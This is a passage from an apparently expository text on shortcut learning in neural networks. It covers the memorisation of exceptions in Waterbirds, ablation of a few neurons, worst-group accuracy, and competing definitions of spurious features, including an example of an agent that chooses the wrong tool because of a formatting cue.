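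On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each training example influenced the model's prediction for that same example. After standard training, the estimates were higher for exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, than for ordinary examples. The new method lowered the estimates and made them more even, as one would expect if the method reduced memorisation.

A simpler remedy is to multiply the loss on exceptions by a larger weight. In a small logistic-regression experiment, this changed the path of training but not the final classifier, whereas shifting the scores changed both. Once a network has fitted every example, the loss on the exceptions is almost zero, so giving it a larger weight has little effect. This may be why GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, often needs early stopping or unusually strong weight decay. Both limit overfitting,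 so the network still makes errors on the exceptions and can learn from them.

### Exceptions in a few neurons

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the memorised exceptions inside a 50-layer convolutional network trained on Waterbirds. Its accuracy before they changed anything was:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
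|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

They switched off one to three neurons (here, channels of the convolutional network) that had the largest weights or the largest effect on the loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 percentage points on the exceptions but by at most 2.2 points on the ordinary groups. Test accuracy on the exceptions stayed relatively stable, which suggests these neurons mainly helped the network recall training examples.

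The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the network misclassified 30% to 52% of the exceptions even in training. Many of them were probably close to the boundary between the classes, where a small disturbance can change the network's answer. The ordinary examples, which it classified with 97% accuracy, were generally farther from the boundary.

You et al. then fine-tuned the network so that its features stayed similar when the most important 0.01% of its neurons were switched off. Worst-group test accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. In a small vision Transformer, the gains were 23.8 and 9.5 points. However, the fine-tuning also emphasizes difficult examples, which could raise worst-group accuracy by itself.

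The shortcut itself seems to be less concentrated. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning involved the whole network. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing information about the core feature. A network could therefore spread a shortcut across many layers and store the exceptions to it in only a few places.

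### Rare subgroups inside the distribution

Waterbirds on land are rare but belong to the training distribution, so an i.i.d. test includes some of the shortcut's failures, although the average may hide them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures reliance on a shortcut as the worst group's error minus the average error. In the cow-and-camel model, the worst group's error is 100% and the average error is 10%, so the difference is 90 points even on an i.i.d. test.

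The gap between a group's training error and its test error shows how much of the test error comes from overfitting. In the Waterbirds network of You and colleagues, the training error on landbirds on water was 52.2% and the test error was 64.3%, so overfitting accounts for only about 12 points of the test error. In the cow-and-camel model, by contrast, the training error on exceptions is zero, so all of the error on new exceptions comes from overfitting.

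If the shortcut works on every example in the training distribution, the i.i.d. results can't reveal it, however they are broken down. *Spurious Tool Use* gives the example of an AI agent that chooses between a web search and a Python interpreter. During training, a particular formatting cue appeared with factual questions but not with mathematical ones. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

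### Competing definitions of a shortcut

Li and colleagues describe three common definitions of a shortcut besides their own. The first, used in the taxonomy of Geirhos and colleagues, relies on test results. The second counts a feature as a shortcut if its link to the label is not causal, and so may break when the data-generating process changes. The third counts features that small adversarial changes can overturn. The imperceptible patterns in CIFAR-10 are shortcuts by the third definition, but whether they qualify under the first depends on whether deliberately altered images count as an o.o.d. test.

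Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended solution, and they say a model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a correlation. Because the intended solution depends on the task, the same feature can be a shortcut in one task and the intended feature in another. If the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the intended feature.

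A shortcut can come from a real correlation in the world or from how someone collected the data. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so even a representative sample will contain that correlation. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the correlation comes from how someone collected them, and more careful sampling can remove it.

Steinmann and colleagues criticise an earlier definition that treats only non-predictive features as spurious, because a spurious feature can match the label perfectly, as location does in the stars-and-moons task. Location is not a shortcut under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, however, because it adds no information beyond what shape provides. Under that definition, the background in the cow-and-camel model would not be a shortcut either if the core feature determined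 the label exactly, even though the learner follows the background on every new example.

Some failures involve no obvious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between the tint and the animal. When every test image was green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. A definition based on visible properties such as tint would not cover this shortcut, but an out-of-distribution test exposes the failure.
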